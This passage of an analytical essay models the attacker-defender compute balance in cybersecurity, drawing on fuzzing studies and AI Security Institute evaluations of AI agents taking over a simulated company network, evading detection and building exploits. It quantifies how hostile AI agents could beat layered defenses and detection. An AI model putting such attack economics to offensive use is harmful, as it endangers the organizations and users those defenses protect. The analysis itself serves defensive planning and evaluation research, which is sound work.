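The same evidence applies to attackers. If 100,000 hostile agents run one model, many of their attempts will fail for the same reason, so the effective N is smaller than the number of attempts. In the 2019 paper, similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among defenses hurts. Lohn has nonetheless sounded less hopeful in public than the models' results would suggest. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an op-ed in which Lohn warned that defense in depth could break down against adaptive attackers at large scale.

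### What a layer costs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Prices are just as scarce. The 2019 paper assumes that a layer with failure probability p costs A/(p − p_best), where A sets the scale and p_best is the failure rate of the best available layer. With A = 1 and p_best = 1%, a layer that fails 43% of the time costs 2.4 and one that fails 10% of the time costs 11. Twenty of the weaker layers cost 48. Matching their combined failure rate takes eight of the stronger ones, which cost 89. This favors using a fair number of middling layers, but the formula is a guess about prices and does not measure compute.

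A layer that uses an AI model to inspect traffic has to read honest requests as well as hostile ones. If a company receives a million requests a day and the model at each layer reads 1,000 tokens per request, each layer uses a billion tokens a day even when nobody attacks, and twenty layers use 600 billion in a month. Suppose each hostile attempt uses 100 million tokens, the budget in the AI Security Institute's tests. If the layers are independent, an attacker needs about 21,000 attempts, or 2.1 trillion tokens, to reach a one in a thousand chance of a breach. The ratio of the defender's tokens to the attacker's for the month is then about 0.3, compared with about 650 for ten layers. If the layers share the one-in-a-million weakness, the attacker needs only 960 attempts to reach the same chance, and the ratio with twenty layers is about 6. With thirty layers it rises to 9, because the ten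 extra layers use more tokens but add almost no protection.

Simple rules that need little compute can do much of this inspection in place of a model, so the amounts could be far smaller. The burden on users is harder to avoid. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, ten layers block 9.6% of them and twenty block 18%. Lohn mentions that defenses slow down work and annoy people, but the equations leave this out. In a survey of the cyber balance, Lohn notes that people already put up with things like remembering thirty passwords and working in rooms cut off from the internet.

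Improving the layers a defender already has may be a better use of compute than adding new ones. In simulations of fights inside a network, CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) found that each added detection tool helped less than the one before. It recommends raising the detection rate of existing tools over adding another of equal quality.

### The intruder's dilemma

Bejtlich's post was a reply to people who quoted the defender's dilemma too often. It adds that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to begin a response. One compromised machine produces many such signs, and an intrusion that spreads produces more. CNA's simulations support this under their own assumptions, since intrusions ended very quickly unless the intruders were several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defenders were at finding them.

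The AI Security Institute's 32-step takeover shows how much the second saying can weaken the first. If defenders had a 10% chance of detecting the intruder at each step, 3.4% of campaigns would finish undetected, and attackers would need about 20 campaigns for an even chance of at least one success. At 30% per step, they would need about 63,000. At $12,500 per campaign, their costs would rise from $250,000 to almost $800 million. They would actually spend less, because defenders would stop most campaigns early.

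An attacker who gets into a machine can still fail to take it over. In a small example from the experiment by Balassone and colleagues, only one of the 13 teams that got into the other side's machine went on to take full control of it. The matches were short, which may explain this result just as well as defense does.

An attacker needs only one opening when it leads straight to the goal, when the damage is done before anyone can respond, or when the attacker doesn't mind being noticed. Lohn's example of the first case is an exposed web service with a flaw that lets an outsider query its database directly, where an input check and a web firewall may be the only layers of defense. In all these cases, the attacker is in a stronger position if each attempt takes few resources. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that criminals already accept many failures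 for a few profitable successes.

Detection favors the defender when an intruder must take many steps inside the network to reach the goal, must stay hidden, and can be stopped by someone acting on the alarm. Bejtlich warns that detection depends on how much of the network defenders can see, which security teams often can't control because other departments own the machines. In a follow-up post, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he concedes that intruders who stay briefly and take little are harder to detect, but he considers this good for the defense because they also achieve less. That argument was stronger when intruders needed time to find what they wanted. An AI agent that can find the one valuable file in a few minutes can stay briefly and still do serious harm.

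## What does fuzzing show about the cost of the next vulnerability?

Defenders who can't count on catching a fast intruder can try to find and fix the flaws it would use to get in. How much compute that takes depends on the discovery curve, which is the number of distinct vulnerabilities found as a function of search effort. Much of the data on this curve comes from fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) report in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* that attackers routinely fuzz programs when building exploits, and that defenders adopted the method to find flaws before attackers do.

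### How a fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzers feed a program random data and watch for crashes. They rarely get far, because most programs reject garbage at once. Coverage-guided fuzzers do better by keeping track of which parts of the code each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The user supplies a few starting inputs, such as small image files for an image viewer. These form the pool.
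2. The fuzzer picks an input from the pool and changes it, for example by flipping one bit.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records which code ran and whether anything went wrong.
4. If something went wrong, the fuzzer reports the error and the input that caused it.
5. If nothing went wrong but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool.
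6. The fuzzer goes back to step 2 until its time runs out.

Step 5 makes the search cumulative because an input that gets past one check in the program becomes the starting point for getting past the next. The loop is also fast. At 1,000 runs per second, one machine tries 3.6 million inputs an hour.

### Known flaws are cheap to find again

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much adding machines helps this search. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Of these programs, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. They fuzzed each of these four times, for six hours each time. Another 25 came from a test suite in which every program contains a known vulnerability, and they fuzzed each of these 20 times, also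 for six hours each time. They fuzzed five of the remaining six programs for four days each and the sixth for 90 days.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by treating each machine as a fixed number of inputs per minute. They counted whatever one machine found in 64 minutes as what 64 machines would find in one. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their useful inputs gained little more from the extra machines than 32 fuzzers that ignored coverage.

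Finding the same vulnerabilities twice as fast took twice as many machines. One machine needed five hours and 40 minutes to find a certain number of the test suite's vulnerabilities, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added only a roughly constant number of vulnerabilities found in the same time, so the number of machines needed for each new one grew exponentially. On some programs, extra machines helped even less. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

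Böhme and Falk explain this with a model in which each flaw has its own fixed chance of being triggered by any one input. If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a search of 10,000 inputs will almost certainly miss it and a search of 10 million will almost certainly find it. If a program's flaws range from very common to extremely rare, with about the same number in each tenfold range of probability, each tenfold increase in inputs uncovers about the same number of new flaws, so the total found grows logarithmically. The pattern breaks down if all the flaws are equally hard to find or only one is left. The model also leaves out the growing pool of inputs, so it helps to explain the measurements but doesn't prove that the pattern must hold.

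### A million sessions on changing code

A defender's software usually keeps changing, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this affects the rate at which fuzzers find bugs. The paper covers about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions on 878 projects, with sessions typically running around ten minutes a day by default. The fuzzers found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The rate fell below 5% at session 26, after about four hours of fuzzing at the default length. It then stayed near a median of 2.19%, with a slight downward trend, through more than 2,000 sessions.

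The early fall in yield fits a logarithmic curve, but the later yields do not. If the code had never changed, each session's yield should have fallen roughly in proportion to one over the session's number, from 4.9% at session 26 to about 0.13% by session 1,000. The actual yield was far higher. New code is the most likely reason, as Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study that traced 77% of fuzzing bugs to recent changes. The comparison with the curve is rough because their rate counts projects with at least one bug, not individual bugs.

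Fuzzing coverage can also fail to keep up as a program grows. The encryption library mbedtls grew steadily over more than 2,000 coverage reports, but the number of lines its fuzzers reached hardly changed. So a defender who has searched a program thoroughly has a large lead over attackers in the old code but almost no lead in newly added code.

### From the curve to an exchange ratio

We can work out an exchange ratio from Böhme and Falk's curve, though they don't calculate one. The formula and figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.

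Suppose a search finds flaw i at a rate pᵢ per unit of effort. After x units, the chance that it has found the flaw is 1 − exp(−pᵢx), and the expected number of flaws found is

S(x) = Σ(1 − exp(−pᵢx))

A defender spends D units on searching and patches everything it finds. An attacker then spends A units on the same kind of search. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it, which has probability exp(−pᵢD), and the attacker finds it, which has probability 1 − exp(−pᵢA). Multiplying these and adding up over all flaws gives

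new flaws for the attacker = S(D + A) − S(D)

The attacker can expect exactly as many new flaws as the defender would have found by continuing for another A units. If the curve is logarithmic, with c new flaws each time total effort grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), this becomes

new flaws for the attacker = c · ln(1 + A/D)

The table gives the results for c = 10.

| Defender's effort per unit of attacker's (D/A) | Expected new flaws for the attacker | Approximate chance of at least one |
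|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The first row shows the ratio when hostile agents hold 49% of all compute and everyone else spends all of theirs on defense. With this bare majority of compute on defense, the attacker still has about seven new flaws to exploit. When D is much larger than A, the number of new flaws is close to cA/D, so the required ratio R is about c divided by the number of flaws the defender will tolerate. If c = 10 and the defender will tolerate an expected 0.1 flaws, the required ratio is about 100. If everyone else spends a tenth of their compute on this defense, they can stay within that limit only if hostile agents hold no more than about 0.1% of all compute.

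The value of c depends on what counts as a flaw. Just over half of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied mainly let someone crash the program or exhaust its resources. Only 2% were buffer overflow writes, which let an attacker overwrite memory and perhaps run their own code. Counting only those lowers c from 10 to 0.2, and the ratio needed to keep the expected number at 0.1 from about 100 to 1.5. These figures are too low, because other kinds of bugs can also be serious. Heartbleed, for example, exposed servers' private keys through an improper memory read.

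In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google fuzzes its software for a month on 2.5 million machines, a hundred times its previous number, and fixes the five new critical bugs it finds. They estimate that an attacker who then used 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more. The formula also gives about five, since five bugs per hundredfold increase makes c about 1.1, and 1.1 × ln(101) is about 5. For an attacker with 5 million machines, Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding one at about 15% or less. The formula gives 1.2 expected bugs and a chance of about 70%, so an attacker with only twice Google's machines looks more dangerous than the paper suggests.

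All these figures are for a single program. Suppose a defender divides 100 units equally among 100 equally important programs, while an attacker uses one unit on a program of its choice. The overall ratio is still 100 to 1, but it is 1 to 1 on the chosen program, where the attacker can expect to find 6.9 new flaws instead of 0.10. The defender would need 10,000 units to get back to 0.10 on every program. An attacker who doesn't care which program it breaks can expect to find about ten flaws by spreading its one unit over all 100, because the first bit of searching in each program is the most productive. These calculations assume that the programs share no code.

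### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

The formula assumes that both sides search the same way, so the attacker keeps finding flaws the defender has already fixed. This is reasonable for two people using the same fuzzer. In Böhme and Falk's test suite, LibFuzzer found the vulnerability in one program, c-ares, within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, and it never found the vulnerabilities in two others. Two searches are less certain to find the same flaws near the limit of what they can reach. *Magma*, a benchmark for comparing fuzzers (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020), stresses that the performance of individual trials varies wildly because fuzzing is so random.

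If the curve is logarithmic with c = 10 and two searchers each find 50 flaws, they should have about 43 in common. Evidence on real searchers suggests much less overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that attackers are unlikely to rediscover any given flaw that defenders find. If so, defensive searching would do little to reduce attackers' supply of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that a 2017 RAND study of zero-days, the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery they knew of, supports Rescorla's claim but doesn't settle it.

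Low overlap could mean that each side has found only a small part of a large supply of flaws. In that case, more searching by the defender would raise the overlap and eventually use up the attackers' supply. Low overlap could also mean that the two sides search in different ways, and then more of the same searching would help much less. If the two methods find entirely different flaws, the attackers get S(A) flaws however large D is. This could happen to a defender who relies on fuzzing when the attackers use AI agents that read the code and reason about it.

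A difference in tool quality is easier to account for. If the attacker's tool finds every flaw ten times as fast as the defender's, A counts ten times over, and the defender's advantage of 100 to 1 shrinks to 10 to 1. Differences of that size are plausible. Böhme and Falk quote the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann as saying that better ways of changing inputs and using feedback can reduce the work needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Defenders can use these methods too, and benefit especially when they have source code that the attackers lack.

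Garfinkel and Dafoe think the vulnerabilities that highly optimized tools find might overlap more than those people find, which would favor defenders. An attacker would then have good reason to use an unusual tool.

### Flaws that defenders find late or leave open

In the formula, the defender also finishes searching before the attacker starts. A different order wouldn't change how many flaws only the attacker knows about at the end, but it would let the attacker use others until the defender finds them. If both sides search continuously, the attacker finds any given flaw first with probability A/(A + D). If they find 100 flaws in a program between them, then at 100 to 1 in the defender's favor the attacker finds about one of them first, which is ten times the 0.10 in the table. At 10 to 1, it finds about nine first.

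Defenders don't patch everything they find. Ding and Le Goues found that developers had left 22% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs unfixed. Many of these were flaky, meaning that the same input didn't reliably reproduce the failure, but developers had also left 12% of the non-flaky bugs unfixed.

Suppose a defender searches with 100 times the attacker's compute and finds 100 flaws. With c = 10, the attacker's own search would find about 54 flaws, nearly all of which the defender already knows about. If 12% of those are still unpatched, the attacker has about 6.5 usable flaws, compared with the 0.10 it gets from flaws the defender missed. Searching a thousand times more wouldn't reduce the 6.5, but using compute to write and test patches would.

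The figure for dangerous flaws is probably lower, because developers most often leave unfixed the bugs that seem harmless, such as inputs that make a program run too slowly. But an attacker may not have to search for the unfixed bugs, since OSS-Fuzz normally publishes its bug reports after 90 days whether or not anyone has fixed the bug.

### Why more searching may help attackers first

On a logarithmic curve, the attacker's expected number of new flaws depends only on the ratio of D to A, so it stays the same if both sides double their effort. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, which has a fixed number of flaws, it rises and then falls as both sides increase their effort equally. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. This rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and to zero with ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call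 this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

At low levels of effort, the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more openings. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) connects this to the fact that the attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't yet found and fixed. As the defender comes close to finding every flaw, though, fewer remain that only the attacker can know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the early stage to a wall that covers half a border. Doubling the wall's length makes it far more than twice as useful, because an attacker can no longer walk around it.

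The defender gains the later advantage only if it can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, because an interceptor can always miss and a ship can't completely surround itself with interceptors. In their simple model of missile defense, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number that hit the ship. A defense that has to stop every hostile message as it arrives may scale the same way. Fixing a flaw, by contrast, ends every attack that relies on it.

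The two results about flaws are compatible. Suppose a program has a finite number of flaws, ranging from common to rare. As both sides search more, the attacker's expected gain first rises, then levels off along the logarithmic part of the curve, and falls only once the defender can find even the rarest flaws. How long the gain stays level depends on how many rare flaws there are. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be "dense" in software, in the mathematical sense. If there are so many that patching barely reduces their number, the attacker's gain may never fall.

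The fuzzing data give little sign that defenders are close to a decisive advantage. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL for 90 days on libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, its coverage of the code was still growing with the logarithm of effort, and growth had sped up partway through. That run measured coverage, not vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that defenders gain the decisive advantage only if they find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Defenders had not yet managed this on the OSS-Fuzz projects, where fuzzers were still finding bugs after 2,000 sessions.

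## How much more do AI agents find and exploit when given more compute?

AI agents look for flaws by reading code and reasoning about it, which a fuzzer can't do, so the discovery curve for fuzzing may not apply to them. Since late 2025, researchers have measured how much more agents achieve when allowed more tokens. Most of these tests use systems with deliberate flaws, but a few use real software, including Firefox.

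### Ways to spend more tokens

An agent can use extra tokens in one long attempt by reasoning longer before each action or by taking more actions, such as running a program or opening another file. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long attempt the agent has to periodically replace its older history with a summary. The agent can also try an answer, learn that it failed, and try another. Attackers often get this feedback just by running the exploit, because they can see whether it worked.

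The other option is to make several separate attempts, in sequence or with many agents in parallel. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success has the same form as in Lohn's blockade model:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q = 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. But attempts by the same model often aren't independent. Suppose an agent always breaks into one target in ten and never breaks into the other nine. Its average success rate is still 10%, but ten attempts on a random target are no more likely to succeed than one. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, so the formula tends to overstate the benefit of trying again.

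Splitting a budget also makes each attempt shorter, which probably makes some tasks harder to solve. In the tests for *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing firm Irregular, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Short attempts would probably have solved few of those. Short attempts can do better on tasks where each one has some chance of success. The study gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long one, and if they were independent, they would have a 72% chance of at least one success.

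*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones, though not on hacking. On one of its tests, TerminalBench, which gives agents tasks to do at a computer's command line, six models averaged 65.7% with one attempt of 10 million tokens. They averaged 72.0% with ten attempts of a million tokens each, where one success in ten was enough. With total budgets under about 5 million tokens, a single attempt did better. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one. If hacking follows the same pattern, a hostile group can't make up for short attempts by running more agents.

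### The Last Ones

The simulated company network in AISI's tests, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the agent starts with access to one part of it. The table shows how far various models got with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
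| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The others come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese models that anyone can download.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the later version of Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

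More tokens clearly helped on The Last Ones. No model completed the takeover with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed to complete it, despite using as much compute as one full attempt of 100 million. The Decoder describes performance as levelling off early for older models such as GPT-4o, but climbing steeply past a million tokens for the newest.

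The point where the gains stop is less clear. In April, AISI found that Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues analyzed five models, and counted a model as leveled off if, at the end of its curve, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point, or about a third of a step. Three models were still improving at the token limit. Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A later version of Mythos had leveled off at a high score, but short of all 32 steps.

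The network was an easy target because its designers had built in a route to full control, nobody was defending it, and the agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results measure only how much compute it takes to attack a poorly defended company once the attacker is already inside its network.

The price of an attempt is less certain than the number of tokens. The $12,500 estimate for Mythos is $125 per million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts a 100-million-token attempt by Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, or $0.85 per million. The difference in models probably explains only part of this gap. An agent rereads its history at every step, and providers usually charge much less for text they have recently processed, but the larger estimate doesn't seem to include this discount. Twenty attempts would cost $250,000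 at the higher price and $1,700 at the lower one.

### Linear, logarithmic or stepped?

Across AISI's short hacking tasks, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. For the example model, which goes from 5% to 30%, each doubling adds about 5 points. If that continued, the model would need another 13 doublings, or about 400 billion tokens per attempt, to reach 100%. Fuzzing has similar returns.

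Returns on a single task look more like a step, with the agent failing below some minimum number of tokens and having a fair chance of success above it. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled human would need, and found that the tokens required rise roughly in proportion to the human time. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human one minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. If the minimums for different tasks are spread over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of tokens brings a few more tasks within reach, so the number of tasks solved rises with the logarithm of the tokens used.

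The returns look much better when measured by the length of tasks the agents can do. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, defined here as the human working time of tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in July 2026, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, as of May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more.

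Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many targets can stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and move on to the next target. A defender who wants to find every flaw in one program has to keep spending well past that budget, which raises the defender-to-attacker ratio for "no breach."

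On the short tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the budgets tested were too small to show where the gains end. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. More tokens added almost nothing on a set of medical questions, where there is less opportunity to check. Extra compute could also help with some defensive tasks more than others, since an agent can test a patch but may never learn whether it was right to ignore a suspicious login.

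### What agents found in Firefox

In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks in Firefox, a heavily tested browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, almost a fifth as many such flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. The model found its first flaw after about 20 minutes, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the search covered nearly 6,000 source files and produced 112 reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) adds that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from this work, so roughly four out of five were not security flaws.

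Turning the flaws into working attacks was much harder. Anthropic gave the model the vulnerabilities it had reported and asked it to use them to read and write a file on the target machine. Only two of several hundred attempts succeeded. The attempts cost about $4,000 in total, or about $2,000 per working exploit. This difficulty helps defenders, because they can fix a flaw without building an exploit, which an attacker may have to pay for on top of the search.

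The gap seems to have narrowed within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview a step change because it can both turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack. Its authors work for Anthropic, which made the model, but Epoch AI, a research group that gathered results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. The $2,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a working exploit with the models that followed Opus 4.6.

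In a blog post of April 29, Schneier (2026) quotes a software team that had received reports of so many serious flaws at once that it wondered whether anyone could keep up. After putting other work aside to fix them, the team concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Schneier agrees, if defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. A decisive win also requires that changing software eventually run out of flaws to find, which had not happened with fuzzers.

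### More compute or a better model?

AISI's estimates allow a rough conversion between extra compute and months of model progress. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Using twenty times the tokens lengthened the horizon sevenfold, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate. Mythos and GPT-5.5 improved faster than the trend, so the same increase in tokens may now equal fewer months of progress.

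Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. AISI found that this made the trend in performance across models released over the previous year about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues traced the improvement on short hacking tasks to newer models solving harder tasks, succeeding more consistently on tasks they can solve, and using fewer tokens. However, AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

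OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its model from September 2026, on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra took full control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens. This was the developer's own test, but an outside one also found an improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. At equal prices per token, Astra's successful attempts would also have cost much less.

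But the improvement was uneven. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Astra scored 52% to Sol's 51% on tasks that involve avoiding detection. So attackers who switched from Sol to Astra would raise the ratio for preventing breaches more than the ratio for catching an intruder.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Hostile agents may not have the best model, because developers can monitor and block people who use a closed model through their servers. Developers lose that control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and about as well on The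 Last Ones as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the closed model's horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open model's. Going by the jump from 2 to 14 hours, an attacker could make up for that by using about 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens. That would shift the ratio by a factor of 2.5 to 5 in favor of a defender with a closed model.

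The 4-to-7-month estimate is only an average over many tasks, and some gaps don't close with more tokens. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, Kimi K3 never reached full control, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Yet Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos first did. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

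On easier tasks, attackers may do better with a cheaper model. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, and Opus 4.6 cost 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2. Defenders can use the cheap models too, but an older model is no disadvantage to attackers who need only routine flaws.

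In a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers warns that rising inference costs will shape who benefits from the best AI. AISI paid only about $10 on average for attempts of up to 50 million tokens, which a small criminal group could easily afford. But the cost of defense grows with the number of programs to protect. At the Opus price, spending 100 million tokens on one program costs $85, and spending that many on each of 1,000 programs costs $85,000. Withers's warning therefore holds even at low prices, although cheaper models will reduce the total cost.

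### Is security like proof of work?

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, published on April 14, 2026, the day after AISI's first results for Mythos, argues that security has become a spending contest. It concludes that widely used open-source code should become safer because many companies will pay for tokens to check it, though such code will also attract more attackers. It also predicts that programmers will add a stage after writing and reviewing code in which agents search for exploits until the money runs out. How much to spend, it argues, depends on what an exploit is worth to an attacker. Willison (2026) linked to the post the same day and took it as showing a strong incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews.

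antirez replied two days later that better models, and faster access to them, will matter more than the number of chips. The reply adds an odd observation about the flaw in OpenBSD. Somewhat stronger models guess less than weak ones, so they are less likely to report a problem there at all, although they still don't understand it. If this is common, a defender who upgrades from a weak model to a middling one might find fewer of the hardest flaws, even by accident.

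The measurements partly support both sides. A model from April 2025 was still improving at 50 million tokens, so for many tasks the ceiling antirez describes lies beyond what most people would spend. But an average over many tasks can keep rising while some tasks remain impossible. Astra could not solve the hardest of Irregular's challenges, and Kimi K3 could not gain full control of V8. The proof-of-work post also relies on a test that doesn't quite fit its claim about finding unknown flaws, because The Last Ones measures how well an agent takes over a weak network.

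If returns to compute are logarithmic, as in the fuzzing example, a defender who has the same model as the attacker and uses slightly more compute can still leave several flaws for the attacker to exploit. In proof of work, by contrast, a side with twice the computing power wins about twice as often.

Defenders can also gain from having a strong model first, whatever their share of compute. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) announced Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave makers of critical software access to Mythos while withholding it from the public. If open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to catch up, those companies have about that long to find and fix flaws that attackers with open models can't yet find. They would lose this head start sooner if someone stole the model or if the hostile agents were already running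 on it.

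## What happens between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere?

Finding flaws first protects people only if the fixes reach their machines before attackers find the same flaws. So far, fixes are well behind discoveries. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws.

### The route to an installed patch

Suppose a model reading the code of an open-source image library flags a function that may write past the end of its memory. The flaw is only a candidate until someone builds the library, makes an image that triggers the error, and checks that an attacker could supply such an image. Agents can do much of this, and more compute lets them check many candidates at once. People still take a long time to decide whether the error matters for security. Stenberg (2026), who leads the data-transfer tool curl,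 writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that this takes hours to days per report for curl, and that better reports take longer to assess. By May 22, Mythos had produced 23,019 candidates in open-source code. According to Anthropic, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726.

Writing the patch is often the quick part. A maintainer, someone responsible for the code, then has to make sure the patch removes the cause and doesn't break programs that rely on the old behavior. Many maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

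The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL now gets about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. These duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they are also an early sign that AI searches overlap more than human searches did, which would favor defenders.

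After review, the project publishes a new version and others repackage it. One flaw in ImageMagick, an image library, can affect 18 or more downstream packages, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). This step depends largely on schedules, and people can change them. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

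Finally, every organization that uses the library has to install the new version. Testing it first commonly takes two to six weeks for an ordinary package. Agents can write and run tests in parallel, but some systems must restart, and their owners have to schedule the downtime. The security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and an installed fix. IBM and Red Hat estimate that fixing a hypothetical flaw separately in each of 285,000 Java applications would take 5.7 million hours of engineers' time, or 20 hours per application (Kumari, 2026, *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*).

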